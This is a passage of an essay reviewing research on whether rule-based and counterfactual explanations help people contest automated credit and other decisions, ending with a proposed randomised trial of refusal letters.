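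The proof works for a bank that approves anyone more likely than not to repay, but it can fail for a more cautious bank. Suppose a bank requires a 90 percent chance of repayment and every applicant has a 91 percent chance. It approves everyone, and 9 percent of its decisions are wrong. The bank then learns a new fact that splits the applicants into two equal groups, with chances of 89 and 93 percent. It refuses the first group, most of whom would have repaid, so 48 percent of its decisions are now wrong. Its decisions have still improved by its own standards, because a 90 percent threshold treats a bad loan as nine times as costly as turning away a good customer.

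The theorem also assumes that the bank learns the new fact about everybody. In a dispute, applicants mostly submit facts that favour them, and the bank has no tested way to decide how much these should count. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that the result is usually a negotiation.

A rule can at least show people what they have to rebut. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a model rates as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. If he learns that the model relied on his diet, and knows enough medicine to make the connection, he can explain why the prediction is probably wrong.

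Our applicant might show that her job counts as new only because another company bought the firm where she has worked for ten years. That would rebut the reason given in her letter, but the bank could still refuse her because of her late payment and low income.

### Enough for a review

Huang and Grote require less of an explanation than Freiesleben and colleagues do. They distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and they consider a decision contestable if the person has enough evidence for a review. A clash between an anchor and a sound intuition could be enough, especially if the mistake must lie close to the applicant's own case. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers comes from this difference in standards.

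Even by the easier standard, Huang and Grote are pessimistic about single counterfactuals. Their main example is discrimination. A rejected job applicant might learn that she would have got an interview if she had been white, which would be enough for a challenge. But perhaps changing only her race or only her gender would not have helped, while changing both would. Finding this would require checking every combination of protected features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. The employer could also send a counterfactual that doesn't reveal discrimination, such as one about having a PhD.

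An exact rule avoids the search through combinations of protected features, for the same reason that it reveals decisive errors in the data. If the rule mentions no protected features, no combination of changes to them would have altered the outcome. Discrimination could still occur through a stand-in such as the harbour district, and the applicant would need someone with access to the model to confirm that the rule is exact.

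### How far intuition goes

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, explain why people expect explanations to support challenges. An explanation describes what a model does, and people use their intuition to judge whether that is reasonable. This can work well. For example, one medical model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors could see that this was wrong. The model had learned it because patients with asthma went to hospital sooner and got faster treatment.

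Intuition is less useful when a pattern is merely strange. Selbst and Barocas cite a finding that employees who had installed a browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. A rejected applicant who received a rule about browsers would probably object, but the pattern might be real, and neither she nor the employer could tell by thinking about it. People can also intuitively accept a false pattern because it fits a familiar story.

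Selbst and Barocas mainly ask whether a lender or employer should use a model's rules at all, and an error about a similar person is useful evidence for that question. The theorems by Freiesleben and colleagues therefore limit what one applicant can achieve with an explanation, but they don't refute the case for using explanations to check models. To address the strange patterns in a model, Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built it and why they made their choices.

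### Letting people test the model

Huang and Grote would let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the field. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues for a similar right and supports it with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, challengers without access to evidence about the system won 1 of 11, while those with at least partial access won 101 of 109.

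Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and a single researcher did all the coding. The coding rules also made stronger cases more likely to count as having access, because in borderline cases he recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. The figures are compatible with his argument but give it little support.

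People can also misread the answers to their own questions. Selbst and Barocas warn that someone who tries out a few changes may settle on the simplest explanation that fits the results, usually one in which each feature works independently. Our applicant could easily ask about a settled job, then about a higher income, receive two refusals and conclude that neither matters. A case worker would know to ask about both together.

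## Studies of people facing automated decisions about themselves

No published study seems to have given if-then rules to people whom a real system had refused and then recorded what happened to them. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers read about someone else's refusal or imagine being the applicant. One large experiment among these included a rule. The others used weights, counterfactuals, similar past cases or statistics, so they provide only indirect evidence about rules.

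The studies also measure different outcomes. A letter could make our applicant feel fairly treated, help her understand the refusal or spot an error, or get her a better result. The result matters most to her, whether that is a loan she should already have had or one she can get later. Spotting an error matters because it can lead to a better result, and understanding the refusal can help with both. Most of the experiments measure whether people feel fairly treated, which has some value of its own but can improve when nothing else about their case has.

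### Reading about someone else's refusal

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, began with 19 people in a laboratory. They read fictional cases in which a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied them the cheapest car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight or froze their bank account. The explanations came in four styles:

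- Input influence lists each factor with its positive or negative weight.
- Sensitivity states how much a factor would have to differ for the outcome to change, as a counterfactual does.
- A case-based explanation describes a similar past customer.
- A demographic explanation gives statistics on outcomes for people of the same age, gender or occupation.

None of these is a rule, but some participants inferred rules from them. One guessed that the insurer's rule was "thou shalt obey all the laws". Another thought the figures were so specific that the computer's cut-offs must be arbitrary, and called them "mean". Rules about numerical features contain such cut-offs, so someone who earns 19,900 euros might react the same way to a letter with the rule "income below 20,000 euros". Other participants objected to judging a person by statistics about other people at all, and no style of explanation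 could answer that.

Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people each judged 12 cases, always with the same style of explanation or with none, and the style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In the second, 65 people saw four companies turn down the same customer, each explaining its decision in a different style. This time the style affected how fair the decisions seemed, and case-based explanations did worst. The researchers suggest that people who keep seeing one style stop noticing it and focus on the facts of the case. Our applicant gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with, so the style a bank chooses may affect her sense of fairness less than side-by-side tests suggest.

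Whether people said they understood the process was only loosely related to whether they said the person deserved the outcome (correlation 0.36). Thinking the process fair was more closely related to thinking the outcome deserved (0.69).

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, varied the amount of information instead of the style. They trained a random forest on public records of home-loan decisions and showed 397 people two applicants whom it had refused. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, whether they had received adequate information about the decision and whether the system was trustworthy:

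| What participants saw | Adequate information | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Also the factors and the applicant's values | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Also a ranking of the factors by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Also three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 |

The first column is unsurprising because people who received more information said they had. The second is more troubling because all four groups judged the same system, and longer explanations did not make it more reliable. Schoeffer and colleagues did not assess how fair the system actually was. The factors it used included gender and marital status, though gender ranked last in importance.

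Their statistical model separates two effects of extra information on trust. More information made people feel better informed (a coefficient of 0.37), and feeling better informed made them trust the system more (0.78), which gives an indirect effect of 0.37 × 0.78, or about 0.29. The remaining direct effect was slightly negative, at −0.09, so more information increased trust overall. The negative effect may arise because details give people something to object to. One participant who saw the fullest explanation complained that gender was a factor and that nobody had said how much it counted.

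### The promise of an appeal

An explanation is only one part of how a bank treats a refused applicant. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, whose loan application a bank had refused. Half of them saw an explanation consisting of weights and counterfactuals. The researchers also varied whether an employee checked uncertain decisions, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

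The explanation made participants rate the information more highly, and the right to appeal made them rate the process as fairer. The process mattered more to their overall judgment (coefficient 0.87) than the information did (0.27). The study found no evidence that human checking made the process seem fairer, although 75 participants asked for more human involvement. If these results carry over to real customers, a bank that wants to seem fair would gain more by offering a right to appeal in its letter than by including a rule that explains the decision.

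However, nobody in this experiment used the appeal or learned whether it worked. A bank could presumably get the same ratings by offering an appeal that never succeeds. Participants may have suspected this, since their ratings of Kim's chance to have a say were still negative with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they averaged −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on its form.

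### Noticing that race changed a prediction

Explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system, and should if the system is unfair. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested this with 160 online workers and the same four explanation styles as Binns and colleagues. They trained a simple model to predict reoffending from the COMPAS records, once on the raw data and once on data processed to reduce racial bias. Each worker rated the fairness of predictions about six defendants. For two of the six, the model trained on raw data would have made a different prediction if the defendant's race had been different.

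Workers rated predictions about those two defendants as less fair, and the difference was clearest with explanations of individual cases. Sensitivity explanations were the most direct. In one, workers read that the model would have predicted no reoffending if the defendant, Nolan, had been white. This lowered the ratings only among workers who already thought using race was unfair. A third of all workers thought it was fair or had no strong view.

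That result needs replication. The particular effect of sensitivity explanations on the biased model was far from significant at first (p = 0.66) and became significant (p = 0.03) only after the researchers accounted for the workers' prior views. Each combination of model and explanation style also had only about 20 workers.

An exact rule for Nolan's prediction would also have to include his race, because it must include every decisive fact. But from a rule such as "if African-American, under 30 and with prior convictions, then high risk", the reader must infer that race was decisive, whereas the counterfactual makes this explicit. Dodge and colleagues did not test rules, and the workers in their study were judging other people's cases. A defendant whose liberty was at stake might react differently to either explanation.

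### Catching errors for money

The best evidence on rules comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine being the applicant in five credit applications. For each one, participants learned the applicant's true circumstances and the algorithm's decision, then chose whether to accept or challenge it. They earned money for every correct answer.

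Some of the decisions were wrong. In some cases the algorithm had used false data about the applicant, and in others its logic was flawed, for example because it ignored a relevant fact. Chance determined which of four explanations a participant received:

- an overview of all the data available to the algorithm
- the features that were important to the decision
- a combination of elements from both
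- a similar combination, plus the exact rule that determined whether the person was creditworthy

On average, people judged the decisions best with the plain overview of the data, rather than with the most detailed explanation, which included the rule. Those who received more information about how the algorithm worked felt more confident that they could judge its decisions, but judged them worse.

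The data overview affected the two kinds of error differently, which the average doesn't show. It helped people challenge flawed logic but made it harder for them to notice false data. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* web page, which summarises the study, calls it surprising that the overview exposed flawed logic better than explanations of the logic did.

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses, neither of which the experiment tested directly. One is that a longer explanation gives people more to search through, so they miss the mistake. The other is that people who know the algorithm's logic check whether it was followed and forget to ask whether it is sound. Our applicant could easily read "late payment and new job", confirm that both are in her file, and conclude that the bank was right. If her job counts as new only because another company bought her employer, the letter has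 distracted her from asking whether the rule is sound.

In this experiment, an overview of the data made false entries harder to find, perhaps because the wrong entry was hidden among many right ones. This also complicates Huang and Grote's advice that banks should show people their records so that they can find errors. But the participants had to judge the whole decision, and a bank might get better results by asking people whether each entry in turn is correct.

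There are several reasons not to reject rules based on this study. The rule always came with other information, so a one-line letter giving only the rule might work better. The researchers counted the algorithm's logic as flawed when its decision differed from their own simplified prediction of who would fall behind on payments, but a real lender may have other reasons to refuse. With four groups of roughly 2,200 people, an experiment can detect differences of a few percentage points, so a statistically significant difference need not be large. Still, this study paid people to be right instead of asking how they felt, and the two measures gave opposite results.

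### People with experience of such decisions

Many participants in these experiments had never been in the applicant's position. In the larger online experiment by Binns and colleagues, only 25 percent had ever applied for a loan, and not all of them had necessarily been refused. Fourteen percent had had a bank account frozen.

Recent studies have recruited people with more relevant experience, but for other purposes. For *I think this is fair* (2025), researchers at the University of Glasgow met 30 people in person, 14 of whom had applied for a loan, and asked them which features a fair system should protect, how to measure its fairness and how large a gap to tolerate. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) involved 18 people, some of whom had experience with loans. Both studies concern how affected people would judge a whole system, and neither tested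 whether an explanation helped anyone deal with a refusal.

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied decisions by public authorities, which are closer to our applicant's problem. They found that people wanted help from others in making sense of a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. A rule might help our applicant make sense of the decision, but she would still need to find out whom to contact and get support in writing her complaint.

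Other research is about the people who make the decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 volunteers decided on parole with and without explanations about bias. Fairer decisions may well help prisoners, but the study does not cover what a prisoner could do with an explanation.

### When feeling better is a loss

The main studies line up as follows:

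| Study | Feelings | Understanding | Spotting an error | Better result | If-then rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues | Yes | Self-rated | No | No | No |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | Yes | Self-rated | No | No | No |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Yes | Rated on Kim's behalf | No | No | No |
| Dodge and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly, through lower ratings | No | No |
| Belton and colleagues | Yes | Tested | Tested | No | In one of four explanations |

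The empty column matters because people's feelings may not be a good guide to results. Suppose the imaginary bank wrongly refuses 100 people because of false entries in their files. It sends them a curt letter, 40 of them complain, and all 40 get their loans. If the bank adds a clear and reassuring explanation that does not mention the false entries, only 25 complain. The bank considers the new letter a success because customer satisfaction rises and complaints fall, but 15 people miss out on loans they would have got after the curt letter.

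These numbers are invented, and none of the studies shows real applicants giving up a valid claim because an explanation satisfied them, but there is evidence for each step. In the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, trust rose although the system stayed the same. The FCA's participants became more confident and less accurate. In the bail experiment described earlier, rule sets that left out race and gender led law students to trust a model that used both. In an exploratory analysis, Yurrita and colleagues found that explanations raised ratings of the information most among people who said they knew little about AI, who are probably the least able to check that information.

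Binns and colleagues also warn that an explanation could make a decision seem more just by playing on people's cognitive biases. They compare this to a "nudge", which steers people without their agreement.

Explanations can also turn people against an unfair system, as they did for the workers who learned that race had changed a prediction. This seems to depend on whether the explanation names the objectionable factor and whether the reader objects to it. When the bank can choose among several true rules, it can decide whether the explanation names that factor.

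Most refusals are presumably correct, and an applicant who is reassured by the bank's letter and accepts a correct refusal avoids a hopeless complaint and may feel less humiliated. But a satisfaction survey does not show whether the refusal she accepted was correct. To test the letter, the bank would have to know which refusals were wrong, then check whether the letter made people more likely to challenge those and less likely to challenge the rest.

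### What refusal notices leave unanswered

American lenders have told applicants for decades why they were refused. Even if lenders published their records, it would be hard to tell from them whether these explanations help applicants. The law entitles every refused applicant to reasons, so there is no similar group without them for comparison. A fall in complaints could mean that a lender makes fewer mistakes or that its customers notice fewer.

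Later approvals are just as ambiguous. Suppose an applicant has heavy debt and a new job, so the imaginary bank refuses him with a score of 3. A year later his job no longer counts as new, his score is 2, and the bank approves him. He would appear in the records as someone who received reasons and was later approved, even if he never opened the letter.

Court records cover only a small and unusual share of disputes. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* argues that most disagreements about automated decisions end in negotiation between the person and the decision maker and are unlikely to reach a court. Only the decision maker then has a record of how often people win.

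Field experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning messages to participants. Researchers have run such experiments with real borrowers, but not to test reasons for refusals. Liao, Martin and Wang, in *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, found that credit warnings reduced default rates by 3.7 to 7 percentage points and made people 4.1 percentage points more likely to take up a loan. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, used a field experiment to test whether knowing their credit score changed student-loan borrowers' behavior.

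We can't infer much about refusal letters from the size of the effect in the first study. A credit warning reaches borrowers while they can still decide to repay on time, but a rule explains a decision the bank has already made. The study does show that lenders can test messages on their customers and measure the results in money instead of opinions.

### A trial with refused applicants

A trial of rule-based explanations could use the same method. Several lenders would randomly send each refused applicant one of three letters. All three would include the notice the lenders already send, so nobody would receive less than the law requires. The first would add nothing, the second would add an exact rule for the refusal, and the third would add that rule and, if there is one, an exact rule for approval that the applicant could still meet.

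The most important measures would be how many people had a wrong refusal reversed and how many later got a loan. Reviewers who did not know which letter a person had received would decide whether a refusal was wrong. The researchers would not need to find every mistake in advance, because random assignment should give each group about the same share of wrong refusals. If one letter led to more reversals of wrong refusals, it would have helped people catch more mistakes.

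The researchers would have to count later loans from other lenders too, since a refused applicant may never return to the same bank. They would also need to follow repayments, because a letter does not benefit people if it helps them get loans they cannot afford. A short test could measure understanding by asking, for example, whether a settled job alone would have been enough to get the loan. Ratings of fairness would come last. The analysis would include everyone who was sent a letter, even those who never read it.

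Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 5 percent of refusals rest on a mistake, and one in ten of these is reversed when people get the ordinary notice, which is 0.5 percent of all refusals. If a rule doubled this to 1 percent, the trial would need about 4,700 people per letter to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. A trial of three letters would need about 14,000 refused applicants, which is more people than the FCA recruited for its experiment but not many for a group of large lenders.

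British lenders already have a reason to do something like this. Belton and colleagues point out that the FCA's rules require firms, where appropriate, to test and monitor whether their communications lead to good outcomes for customers.
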